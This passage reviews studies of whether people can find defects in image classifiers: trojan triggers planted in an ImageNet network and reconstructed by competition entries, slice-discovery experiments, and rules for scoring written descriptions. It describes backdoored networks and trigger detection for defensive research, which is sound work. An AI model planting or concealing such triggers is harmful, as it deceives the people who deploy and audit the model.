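The same effect can produce a false success. TABOR's images for the style triggers looked essentially like noise, but 45% of people chose the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. They could have checked this with a control group that saw images synthesised from a network without the triggers. If 45% of that group had also chosen jellybeans, TABOR's apparent success would not have come from the trigger. Without this control, 12.5% isn't a reliable baseline for any individual question.

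The choice of alternatives also makes some questions easier than others. The alternatives to the fork were a car, an oven, a refrigerator, a bowl, a laptop, a faucet and a stapler, so anyone who saw something thin with prongs could pick the fork. The alternatives to the donut were all baked goods, including a muffin and a croissant. This may partly explain why, with the combined display, 88% of people picked the fork and only 45% picked the donut.

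The options for the natural objects also left out a more important source of confusion. An image synthesised to make the classifier answer "cicada" may show a cicada, or something that normally goes with cicadas. A real user would have to work out which parts of the image belong to the class and which reveal the fault. Participants never had to, because neither "cicada" nor "insect" was an option.

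Participants could match one set of pictures to another picture or a word without knowing that a classifier was involved, so their scores measure how recognisable the images were. They weren't asked what the fork does to the network, or whether it works in every picture. The strawberry patch makes the network answer "goose" only in pictures of red wolves, but participants only had to answer "strawberry". Participants also couldn't report that they saw no trigger, so the survey couldn't measure false alarms.

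Casper and colleagues gave the same questions to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to see whether software could replace the participants. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was at most 21% for any method. People were therefore better judges than CLIP, despite the survey's weaknesses.

### The 2024 competition

The researchers then offered $4,000 for a new method that would beat 49% in a test with another 100 people. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries.

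**RFLA-Gen2**, by Yun and colleagues, won and set a new record. Like RFLA-Gen, it retrains an image generator to draw patches that cause the wrong answer, but it penalises patches that look like the class itself. It also compares the network with a clean one to find new confusions, which help it select patches. For example, if a spoon triggers the answer "lawn mower", the network may begin to mistake other spoon-like things for lawn mowers.

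**FEUD**, by Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, came second. It first optimises a rough patch, again with a penalty for resembling the class. CLIP then helps produce a short description of the patch, and a diffusion model (a program that generates realistic pictures) redraws the patch using that description.

**TextCAVs**, by Nicolson, came third and produces words instead of pictures. It adapts TCAV, which needs a collection of example images for each concept. CLIP represents words and pictures as lists of numbers in a common space, and Nicolson trained a linear layer $W$ that translates CLIP's numbers into the network's activations. For a word $c$ with the CLIP representation $e(c)$, this gives a concept direction without any pictures of the concept:

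$$v_c=W\,e(c)$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as in TCAV. Nicolson used a language model to list words related to the ImageNet classes and measured each word's effect on the faulty network and on an ordinary ImageNet network. The explanation is the five words with the largest difference in effect between the two networks. "Cicada" largely cancels out because an ordinary network may also associate it with insects, but "fork" should stand out.

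**Prototype Generation**, by Tagade and Rumbelow, came fourth. It optimises the pixels directly with very weak restrictions and encourages the images to differ from one another, so that some may show the trigger. Maximising the class score alone had tended to produce the ordinary features of the class.

Tagade and Rumbelow deliberately chose weak restrictions, because stronger ones can make an image easier to recognise but also add plausible details that have nothing to do with the network. FEUD takes this risk, since the diffusion model may draw a clear picture of the wrong thing if FEUD's description is wrong. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), the caption for the fork mentions a fork twice, but the one for the apple describes "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands". One of FEUD's developers calls the work "still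 very experimental" in Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan-Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*.

The organisers had published the 12 triggers, which weakens the new record as evidence. Entrants could check their images against the answers during development and adjust their methods until the images resembled the triggers. The two methods that compare the network with a clean one also had help that many users wouldn't have, because the original is available to someone who adapts a public network but not to someone who buys a network with unknown origins.

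None of the entries solved the style triggers. People could by then recognise every patch and every natural object with at least one method, including the earlier methods. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be bad at showing styles, or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognise these styles in any display. To separate the two explanations, one could show people ordinary pictures redrawn in a style such as wood grain and ask the same multiple-choice question. If people failed on those too, better synthesis methods wouldn't solve the problem.

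### Four secret triggers without a list

In a second task, the organisers tested whether teams could name four further triggers that they had kept secret. There were no options to choose from, and each team had one guess per trigger. All four were natural objects. The teams submitted the following guesses:

| Entry | Spoon (causes "lawn mower") | Carrot ("drum") | Chair ("coho salmon") | Potted plant ("punching bag") |
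|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

The guesses in italics were wrong. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* credits RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs with four correct answers each, FEUD and Prototype Generation with three each, and SNAFUE with one. As in the survey, a stronger trigger wasn't necessarily easier to find. Four teams found the chair, which had the weakest effect (17.6%), but only three found the potted plant, which had the strongest (40.0%).

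This task is a better test of the methods than the main competition, because nobody could tune a method to the answers. The five entries averaged three correct guesses out of four, which would be very unlikely without real information about the network. TextCAVs may do worse on unusual triggers, because it can report only words on its list. Everyday words such as "spoon" and "chair" are likely to be there, but a rarer word could be missing even if the network responded to it strongly.

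The wrong guesses suggest how much the multiple-choice format had helped. A barrel looks rather like a drum, and boxing gloves go with punching bags, but the survey's options for natural objects mostly excluded such ordinary associations with the class. SNAFUE also allows a rough comparison of the two formats. Laypeople in the survey recognised natural objects from its images 77% of the time, but Hieu Minh Nguyen, who used the method in the competition, named only one in four. He was a single contestant and the triggers were different, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the list of options.

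The successes, on the other hand, are weak evidence of what ordinary users could do. The contestants were specialists who had six months, could write their own software and were allowed to use "any means necessary". They could have tested a suspicion directly on the network. They also knew there were exactly four triggers, all natural objects, whereas an engineer who checks a new network doesn't know whether it contains any.

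### Checking a suspicion

Outside a survey, people don't have to be certain of what a synthesised image shows, because they can test their guess. The fork trigger makes the network label 30.8% of pictures that contain a fork as "cicada". If someone suspects a fork and runs the network on ten such pictures, the probability of at least one "cicada" is $1-0.692^{10}$, or about 97%. A network without the trigger would almost never produce that label. So a display that suggests the right object to only one user in three could still be useful if users check their guesses.

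This check also addresses a problem that Casper and colleagues raise about synthesised images. Even if an image looks like a fork, the network may be responding to a pattern that people don't notice. Testing the network on photographs of real forks can show whether forks themselves cause the answer. Survey participants had no access to the network, so the benchmark doesn't test this part of debugging.

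MIT CSAIL's competition page lists no record after 2024, and later research on triggers often has a different goal. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, 2025) also uses a diffusion model to reconstruct triggers without training data, but evaluates the reconstructions by how well software can use them to tell clean networks from trojaned ones. It is up to 7.1% more accurate than its competitors on BackdoorBench, a standard collection of such networks. This is useful for screening, where an alarm is enough to reject a network, but the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether a person could name the triggers after seeing the reconstructions.

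## Asking people to describe a failure in their own words

A survey participant choosing from a list of eight options only has to decide which one fits. If she has to describe the failure herself, she must notice a pattern, judge whether it affects the model's predictions, and put it into words, as the students in the husky and wolf experiment did. This is closer to the job of an engineer who has just received a classifier.

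### A cue or a slice

A description may name a cue that the model uses, such as snow, or a slice. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable feature and on which the model does badly, such as wolves without snow.

Cues and slices often occur together. A classifier that relies on snow will fail on wolves without snow and on huskies with snow, so someone who has found those slices can guess the cue. But a slice doesn't have to come from an irrelevant cue, since a model may miss distant aeroplanes because they cover few pixels. A classifier can also rely on a cue without failing on any test images, if they share the bias of the training data.

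A claim about a slice is easier to check than a claim about a cue, because it only requires collecting inputs that fit the description and measuring the model's accuracy on them. Checking a claim about a cue requires adding or removing the cue and seeing whether the output changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the hospital tag.

### Descriptions of grouped errors

A slice-discovery algorithm represents each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers, and then groups similar images on which the model makes many errors. The groups have no captions, so a person still has to say what the images in each one have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who do this describe the model's failures correctly.

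The researchers trained a network to detect everyday objects in photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and planted no defects. They chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced four slices each, for a total of 40. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 more sets by drawing at random from the photographs in which the network had missed the object.

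The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning, and each worked through 12 sets. They first saw 40 random photographs of the object, with the model's mistakes marked. Then they saw 20 photographs from the set, and the model's accuracy on these and on the whole test set. They described the group on which they thought the model did badly, selected the photographs that fitted their description, and rated how hard it had been to find a description. They didn't know which algorithm had produced the set. Three students saw each set, and the study collected 180 descriptions in total.

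Without planted defects, the researchers had no answer key, so they checked each description against the model. Let $D$ be the test photographs that contain the object, $\Phi$ the ones among them that fit the description, and $A$ the share in which the model detects the object. The performance gap is

$$\text{Gap}=A(D)-A(\Phi)$$

A description counted as correct if the model's detection rate for the whole class was more than 0.2 higher than its rate for the images described. For example, if a model detects 70% of all trains but only 33% of trains in fog, the gap is 0.37, so the description "trains in fog" counts as correct.

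Finding every photograph that fitted a description would have taken too long, so the researchers used CLIP to rank the photographs by similarity to the description, looked through the top of the ranking, and kept up to 40 that fitted. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name alone. They left 44 of the 180 descriptions out of the accuracy figures because they found fewer than 15 suitable photographs for each.

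| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Students also found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors. But for correctness, only the difference between Domino and random errors was significant.

The omitted descriptions make the comparison less certain. Judging from the published percentages and standard errors, the researchers could check about 51 of the 60 descriptions of random errors, but only about 41 for PlaneSpot and 44 for Domino. If all the omitted descriptions were wrong, about 30% of descriptions would be correct for random errors, 33% for PlaneSpot and 53% for Domino. Domino would still be ahead, but PlaneSpot would have almost no advantage over random errors. This assumption is pessimistic, since a model can easily do badly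 on a rare group, so some of the omitted descriptions may be correct.

The percentages also include some successful guesses. Someone who knows that image networks struggle with small, dark or half-hidden objects could write a correct description without looking at the slice. The experiment had no group that wrote descriptions without seeing the slice, so nobody knows how many would have been correct from general knowledge alone.

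### Slices that look coherent

Earlier researchers had often judged a slice by whether its photographs had something obvious in common. Johnson and colleagues tested this approach on the slices from the two algorithms. The number of photographs that fitted a description had almost no correlation with the size of the performance gap (0.08, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices.

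The researchers suspect that this happens because the algorithms look for groups with many errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes, including 30% of the 200 that stand behind a fence. The fence makes no difference, but the model still misses 60 of these giraffes, and an algorithm could put 20 of them into one slice. A student would see 20 similar pictures, all of them mistakes, and reasonably write "giraffes behind a fence". She would have described the pictures accurately, but she would be wrong to think that the model misses giraffes more often when they stand behind a fence.

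To avoid this error, she would need to see the other 140 giraffes behind fences, which the model detected. Several students asked for more than the 20 photographs displayed. One wanted to retrieve other images to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was".

All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different descriptions. Different descriptions may not always conflict, because broccoli on a pizza may also be small or partly covered by cheese, and the model could do badly on all three kinds of broccoli.

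### Completing a sentence about the AI's mistakes

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) let people test their descriptions as they worked. Its 26 participants, recruited through Prolific, were all native English speakers with some programming experience, but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning.

The participants examined two classifiers with well-known defects. One distinguished waterbirds from landbirds but was influenced by whether the background was water or land. The other sorted celebrity portraits into blond and not blond but was influenced by the person's gender, as in the reproducibility study.

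The display showed images from a single class, with the model's correct predictions on the left and its mistakes on the right. Participants saw no attribution maps or other explanations. They completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it." The program then used CLIP to find the images that resembled the phrase and calculated an error score. If $h$ is the share of the mistakes that match the phrase and $a$ is the share of the correct predictions that match it, the paper's definition simplifies to

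$$\text{error score}=h-a$$

For example, if "trees" matches 80% of the mistakes and 30% of the correct predictions, the score is 0.5. A useless phrase scores 0, and one that separates the mistakes perfectly scores 1. Participants could see the result and try another phrase. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset.

Many participants found the known defects. The paper lists the phrases that earned them their highest error scores. For the birds, 10 of the 25 were "forest", "forests" or "trees", and for the portraits, 9 of the 19 were "men" or "males". These phrases describe slices of the data (waterbirds in front of trees, and blond men). Participants did not have to say that the classifier treats water as a sign of a waterbird.

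Participants also reported problems that the researchers hadn't known about, such as the portrait classifier's consistent failures on people with "dirty blonde" or "bleach blond" hair. A prepared list of features might well have left these hair colors out. But people may disagree about whether dirty blonde counts as blond, so some of these failures could be due to debatable labels.

Some phrases were not useful because they were too general or only named the class, such as "birds". Lee and colleagues note that some people found only errors linked to something visually obvious.

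The error score makes it hard to tell how much people understood. One participant wrote, "I was honestly having fun trying different prompts". Someone who tries ten phrases and sees that "men" scores highest has found a real defect, but may not have noticed it in the pictures. The highest-scoring phrases show what people can find with immediate feedback, which the students in Johnson's study didn't have.

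### From a phrase to a repaired model

*Clarify* also uses the phrase to repair the model. CLIP divides the training images of the affected class into those that match the phrase, $D_{>}$, and those that don't, $D_{\le}$. Retraining then minimises the larger of the two average losses:

$$\max\bigl(L(f,D_{>}),\;L(f,D_{\le})\bigr)$$

Suppose that 95 of 100 blond people in the training data are women, with an average loss of 0.1, and five are men, with an average loss of 0.9. Halving the men's loss would lower the overall average only from 0.14 to about 0.12, so ordinary training puts little emphasis on their errors. The same change would lower the new objective from 0.9 to 0.45, so retraining concentrates on the men, which amounts to giving their images more weight. The method needs no new images and changes only the last layer of the network.

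The researchers measured accuracy in the worst of the four groups formed by class and cue:

| Accuracy in the worst group | Birds | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Standard training with balanced classes | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| *Clarify*, average participant | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| *Clarify*, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO, which knows the group of every training image | 81.3% | 89.2% |

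The 2023 version of the paper, *Interactive Model Correction with Natural Language*, reports an average improvement of 7.3 points across the two datasets. The 2024 version reports 17.1 points but doesn't name the baseline, and the improvement depends heavily on which one is used. Compared with standard training, the average participant's phrase improved the worst group by 6.4 points on the birds and 52.6 points on the portraits. Compared with training with balanced classes, the improvements were 21.2 and 17.9 points.

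The repair also lowered overall accuracy, from 96.0% under standard training to 84.1% for the birds, and from 95.4% to 93.2% for the portraits.

These averages are probably better than users would achieve in practice, because they are based on the phrase from each participant that led to the best worst-group accuracy. The researchers could choose that phrase because they knew which group every test image belonged to. A user still looking for the defect doesn't know this and would have to rely on the error score.

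A successful repair doesn't prove that the description was right, either. For the portraits, the phrases that worked best for individual participants include "smiles", "glasses" and "white backgrounds", which may happen to divide the images partly by gender. The paper doesn't test retraining with arbitrary words, which would have shown how much of the improvement depended on a correct description.

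The researchers also used the program on ImageNet themselves, starting from keywords suggested by software, and described 31 slices. For example, the network recognised sliding doors inside buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult images from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. This is good evidence that people can use such descriptions to find and reduce errors that nobody planted, though here the people had developed the method.

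### Practitioners with many kinds of explanation

Explanations played a much larger part in an experiment at Delft University of Technology. For *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues asked 18 machine learning practitioners to examine a classifier for ten bird species. In the scenario they presented, an intern had built the classifier and a company wanted to know whether it was ready for use. Six of the practitioners had little or no experience with image models, five had some, and seven had at least four years of it.

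The researchers had chosen the training images to create several defects. Every gila woodpecker appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus. The pine grosbeaks were all red males, so the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. It recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, but still classified them correctly because the test images also showed water.

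Practitioners could move freely between several displays:

- a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the model takes each species for each other species
- the images, with SmoothGrad maps
- statistics on highlighted features, such as how often images classified as gila woodpeckers had a highlighted cactus
- a search page for combinations of features
- a page about the features by which an expert would recognise each species

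The researchers had produced the statistics by paying crowdworkers to name what the maps highlighted, so the practitioners didn't have to find all the words themselves. Someone who saw "cactus" in a list of features only had to realise that a cactus was a bad reason to predict a woodpecker.

Each session lasted an hour, and the practitioners thought aloud. They earned one point for identifying a bug and proposing a suitable correction, or half a point for identifying the bug alone. Balayn and colleagues report that two-thirds of the practitioners succeeded. The average was 3.5 bugs with corrections, and some experienced practitioners found as many as seven.

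Most people began with the confusion matrix and picked a pair of species that the model confused. Selecting a cell brought up four columns of images: two of correct predictions, one for each species, and two of confusions, one for each direction. People could compare the maps in these columns to form a hypothesis about a feature, then check it against more images or the overall statistics. Others started with a surprising feature in the statistics and looked for it in individual maps.

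Finding some bugs required both the statistics and the photographs. The statistics showed that the model used red to recognise pine grosbeaks. The only American goldfinch that the model mistook for a pine grosbeak looked red because of the brightness of the photograph. The crowdworkers' labels didn't cover brightness, so the statistics alone couldn't reveal this.

### Where the practitioners went wrong

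Inexperienced people who found fewer than two bugs didn't know where to begin. Three very experienced practitioners also found fewer than two, because they didn't want to debug a model by looking at its features. The researchers left these three out of their plots, so experienced people look more successful there than they were.

Many practitioners paid attention only to mistakes and forgot that the classifier could also have a problem with a species it classified accurately. They usually noticed the water in the merganser images only by accident or after a hint. Searching for a slice with many errors can't reveal the cue in this situation, because the available images contain no such slice.

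Correct predictions also misled some practitioners, who assumed that features highlighted in correctly classified images must be good and that those highlighted in misclassified images must be bad. This assumption fails for a model that recognises woodpeckers by cacti, because the cactus often leads to a correct answer.

Others generalised from a few images. One practitioner decided that the model relied too much on colour for most species, looked at further images that seemed to confirm this, and never worked out which colours and species were affected. Practitioners also rarely questioned the explanations, and only two asked how the program calculated the maps.

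The experiment doesn't show how many bugs the practitioners would have found without explanations, because all of them were given explanations. The researchers also discussed four failures with every participant and gave some participants hints, so the success rate of two-thirds reflects the combined effect of the explanations, expert information about birds and the experimenters' help. The errors are more informative than the success rate because the recorded reasoning shows how people can misread an explanation even when it marks the right feature.

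### Saying what a map highlights

Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, used a much simpler question to compare ten explanation methods. They trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs, each on a biased set of images. In the first set, every cat was on a cushion. In the second, every dog was next to a grid, and in the third, every cat was with a person. The images of the other class were normal in each set.

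Several of the ten methods were versions of their own, which works as follows:

1. The computer divides the image into regions and arranges them in a tree, with large regions near the root and their parts further out.
2. It covers each region and measures the effect on the network.
3. It selects the regions whose effect stands out from that of neighbouring regions in the tree.
4. It adds the importance of each region to that of its parts, so that a dog's eyes rank above its owner's eyes if the dog's face matters and the owner's doesn't.

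In the version called Tree-CaOC, a region's effect also depends on the network's outputs for other images. The computer ranks a collection of images by their score for the class, covers the region in the image being explained, and ranks the collection again. If the image falls from 10th to 60th place, the region has an effect of 50. IG-Tree-CaOC does the same but uses Integrated Gradients to form the regions.

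The researchers recruited 34 volunteers, more than half of whom weren't experts in AI. For each bias and method, volunteers looked at explanations of five correctly classified images and said what the highlighted regions referred to. The table gives results for six of the methods. Each cell lists the percentages of volunteers who named the bias, named the animal, and couldn't tell, in that order. The remaining volunteers mentioned the background without naming the bias.

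| | Cats on cushions | Dogs with grids | Cats with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 12 / 41 / 35 | 3 / 82 / 12 | 21 / 26 / 38 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 12 / 71 / 15 |
| LIME | 6 / 47 / 38 | 6 / 59 / 35 | 35 / 3 / 47 |
| ACE | 0 / 70 / 30 | 44 / 3 / 35 | 6 / 26 / 62 |
| Tree-CaOC | 19 / 28 / 25 | 47 / 9 / 31 | 36 / 6 / 36 |
| IG-Tree-CaOC | 0 / 88 / 12 | 26 / 32 / 38 | 39 / 3 / 39 |

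Tree-CaOC was the only method in the table that did reasonably well on all three biases. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that it gave the best results for all three. It did for the cushions, but IG-Tree-CaOC was slightly ahead for cats with people. For the grids, the percentages for Tree-CaOC and ACE correspond to 15 people naming the bias with each method. Tree-CaOC's percentage is higher only because two fewer people seem to have answered for it.

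Even with the best method, fewer than half of the volunteers named the bias, but the others may still have read the maps correctly. If Grad-CAM highlighted the cat, a volunteer who answered "the cat" read the map correctly, although her answer counted against the method. In that case, either the map was wrong or the network really used the cat for those five predictions. The researchers tested the networks on unbiased images, but accuracy on a whole class can't show how much each of the five predictions depended on the cushion.

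The volunteers also had a narrower task than the practitioners in Delft: they had to recognise a highlighted object, but not decide whether the network should use it or predict where the network would fail. Because nearly all of them seem to have judged every method on the same images, a person who recognised the cushion in one method's maps could have looked for it in the next method's.

### Which of the studies test explanations

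The four studies differ in what people saw, what they had to describe, and what the researchers compared:

| | What people saw | What they described | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Grouped errors | A slice | Random errors |
| Lee and colleagues | Correct and incorrect predictions, with an error score for each phrase | A slice | Other ways of training the model |
| Balayn and colleagues | Predictions, several kinds of explanation and information about birds | Mainly cues and their causes in the data | None |
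| Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues | Explanations of correct predictions | A highlighted region | Other explanation methods |

Only the volunteers who looked at cats and dogs took part in a controlled comparison of explanation methods. We can use their answers to judge which maps are easier to read, but not whether any map is better than the plain pictures. Every cat had a cushion under it, so some people might have named the cushion without a map.

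Johnson and colleagues included a plain baseline, but they used it to test whether grouping errors helps. People given a slice know which inputs to look at but have to work out for themselves why the model fails on them. In the *Clarify* experiment, many laypeople found a known defect within minutes without being shown any explanations, which is a hard baseline for an explanation method to beat.

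A direct test could show participants the *Clarify* display without the error score, add attribution maps for a random half of them, and ask everyone what the model relies on. It should include a sound classifier, to count false alarms, and one with a defect like the mergansers' water. Explanations have the most to add in the second case, because the predictions look normal and people who see only those have little reason to suspect a defect.

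## How a written description is scored

To count how many people found a defect, someone first has to score each participant's written description. There are several scoring rules, and the same description can earn full marks under one and almost none under another.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A classifier sorts photographs into huskies and wolves, and its makers have deliberately made it rely on snow. They run it on 700 photographs of huskies, so every answer of "wolf" is a mistake. Of these photographs, 200 show snow, 200 show the dog outdoors without snow, and 300 show it indoors. Three participants describe what the classifier relies on. One writes "snow", another "outdoor background" and the third "pointed ears".

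| Description | Pictures that fit | "Wolf" when it fits | "Wolf" when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 200 | 80% | 10% |
| Outdoor background | 400 | 45% | 10% |
| Pointed ears | 600 | 30% | 30% |

The 45% is an average. The classifier answers "wolf" for 80% of the outdoor pictures with snow and 10% of those without, and half of the outdoor pictures have snow.

### Comparing the text with an answer key

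The most direct method is to have coders (people who mark texts by a written rule) compare each description with the answer key. Suppose the rule gives one point for the planted cue, half a point for a broader category that includes it, and nothing for anything else. The three descriptions then get 1, 0.5 and 0.

Half a point seems fair for "outdoor background", because a developer who read it would at least examine the background instead of the dogs. But the amount is a convention. The evaluators in the husky and wolf experiment accepted "background" as equivalent to snow, so they would have given this participant full credit, while a researcher testing whether people can name the exact cue would give her none.

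Coders also need a rule for false extra claims. Suppose a fourth participant writes "snow, trees and the colour of the fur". If any mention of snow is enough, as it was in that experiment, she gets full marks for a list of guesses. Coders can instead record both the share of the key that her answer covers (all of it) and the share of her claims that the key supports (one in three). The harmonic mean, a common way to combine these figures, is 0.5 here. The answer "outdoor background" gets the same mark, although it was vague rather than a list of guesses, so it is better to report both figures.

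Coders can mark a claim about trees as wrong only if the experimenters have checked that trees make no difference to the classifier, because a claim missing from the answer key may still be true.

The scoring rule should also specify how complete an answer must be. "It looks at the snow" names the cue, but "it calls huskies wolves when there is snow" also gives the direction of the effect. If the rule requires only the cue, both answers get the same score.

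### Agreement between coders

If two coders often disagree, a participant's mark depends on who happened to read her answer. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading, though, because coders who give nearly everyone the same mark will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each coder had given as many passes and fails as they did, but at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

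Suppose two coders mark 100 descriptions. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree on 10, with each coder passing five that the other fails. They agree on 90%, but each passes 90 descriptions, so chance agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ and kappa is $(0.90-0.82)/(1-0.82)$, or about 0.44. If both had passed 45 and both had failed 45, with the same 10 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

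An experiment in which almost everybody finds the defect can therefore produce a low kappa even if the coders are careful. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) gives a milder example, in which three language models marked short answers. In English, pairs of models agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of answers, but their kappas were only 0.773 to 0.897.

Papers often label kappa values with words such as "substantial" or "almost perfect". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* notes that the researchers who introduced these labels described their cut-offs as arbitrary. Another review, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warns against comparing kappas across studies. Publishing the full table of passes and fails is more informative. If descriptions can earn partial credit, a weighted kappa is more suitable, because it treats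 a disagreement between 0.5 and 1 as smaller than one between 0 and 1.

Even a perfect kappa shows only that the coders apply the rule in the same way, so if the key is wrong, they will make the same mistakes.

### Sorting the text into a fixed list

Coders can also sort descriptions into categories that the experimenters have prepared, instead of judging how close each description is to the key. In their cat and dog experiment, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues sorted answers by whether they named the bias, the animal or the background, or said that the participant did not know. If the categories are features, experimenters can count hits and false alarms as they would if participants had ticked boxes.

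On a checklist, people can mark a feature such as the background as irrelevant, but a written answer doesn't record which features they rejected. Someone who writes only "snow" may have ruled out the ears or never thought about them, so written answers will usually appear to contain fewer false alarms.

How a vague answer is scored also depends on the list. If the list contains "background", then "outdoor background" clearly belongs there. If it contains "snow", "grass" and "furniture" instead, the coder has to choose one of them or put the answer under "other".

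Answers the experimenters didn't anticipate also go under "other", even if they are true. Johnson and colleagues raise this objection to tests that compare a tool's output with groups on which a model is already known to fail. Researchers rarely know all such groups, so these tests give credit only for rediscovering known errors. A list is safest with generated images like the abstract animals.

### Treating the text as a prediction

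Experimenters can score a description without a key by testing what it implies about the model. They collect pictures that fit the description and pictures that don't, run the model on both, and compare its answers. For the three descriptions, the rates of "wolf" answers differ by 70, 35 and 0 percentage points. These differences are proportional to the coders' marks, so both methods rank the descriptions in the same order.

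The proportions match only by coincidence. The coders' half point was a convention, but the 35 points depend on how many outdoor pictures have snow in them. If 90% had snow, the classifier would answer "wolf" for 73% of outdoor pictures and the difference would be 63 points, whereas if 10% had snow, it would be 7 points. The same two words would therefore score much better on photographs taken in Norway in January than on photographs taken in Spain in June, even with the same classifier and the same understanding of it. A vague description gets partial credit here because it happens to pick out many of the pictures that contain the real cue.

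Whether a description passes also depends on which pictures are used for comparison. Johnson and colleagues used the whole class and required a gap in accuracy of more than 0.2. The invented classifier recognises 70% of all the huskies, 20% of those in snow and 55% of those outdoors. The gap is therefore 0.50 for "snow" but only 0.15 for "outdoor background", which would fail. "Outdoor background" would pass if the comparison used only the indoor pictures, because the gap would then be 0.35.

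*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that doesn't require labelled photographs. A language model uses the description to write prompts for ten pictures that the classifier should score high and ten that it should score low, and an image generator produces them. The experimenters then sort the classifier's actual scores into high and low. The description's mark is the share of the 20 pictures predicted correctly.

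On average, "snow" would score 85% under this rule (eight of ten pictures with snow and nine of ten without), "outdoor background" 67.5% and "pointed ears" 50%, which is what a useless description scores. With only 20 pictures, luck has a large influence. If each description were tested on its own set of pictures, "outdoor background" would equal or beat "snow" about one time in ten.

Even the correct description scores only 85%, because the classifier doesn't always answer "wolf" when there is snow. Li and colleagues planted the reliance in their models, so they could also score the correct description and use its score as an upper limit. Without that limit, a score of 80% might look mediocre, although it is close to the best possible.

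Generated pictures can distort the comparison. An image generator asked for a husky outdoors may often add snow, and the description "outdoor background" would then score higher than it would on real photographs.

Experimenters should score a description on new pictures, because people can describe an accidental pattern in the examples they saw, and the description will then fit those examples well. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) sets out a procedure for language models in which researchers divide the test examples in two, define each description without looking at the errors in the second half, and then apply it unchanged to that half. This also prevents an experimenter from deciding, after seeing the results, that "outdoor background" meant snow.

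Some descriptions predict well even though they contain nothing specific to the defect. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) reports a test for this, using descriptions of features inside robot-control models. The researchers measured how well each description separated video clips that strongly activated its feature from other clips, then repeated the measurement with the descriptions shuffled among the features. The correct descriptions did better in 11 of 12 cases. But one scored 0.97 while the shuffled ones still reached 0.92 (guessing gives 0.5), because several features were active when the robot carried something. Researchers could run a similar check in a defect experiment by also scoring each participant's description on a different classifier.

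### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

The share of pictures called wolves that fit a description is a poor measure of the description, because wrong answers can score higher than the correct one. The classifier called 210 pictures wolves. "Snow", the correct answer, fits 160 of them (76%), but "outdoor background" and "pointed ears" each fit 180 (86%), and "a dog" would fit all 210.

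Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined this problem for descriptions of single units in a network. Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The share of activating pictures that fit the description (recall) is perfect for "pet", but also for "animal". The share of fitting pictures that activate the unit (precision) is perfect for "pet", but also for "dog" and "cat". A measure that penalises both kinds of error is the overlap, or intersection over union:

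$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{pictures that fit and activate the unit}}{\text{pictures that fit, activate the unit, or both}}$$

By this measure, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. For the husky classifier, the measure uses "wolf" answers instead of activations, and "snow" scores 0.64, "outdoor background" 0.42 and "pointed ears" 0.29.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of the labels from a correct concept, which made it too narrow, or doubling the number of labels, which made it too broad. The score from a reliable measure should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed, including the overlap and the ordinary correlation. The difference between two averages, the simplest way to score a description as a prediction, failed because it often didn't penalise descriptions that were too narrow.

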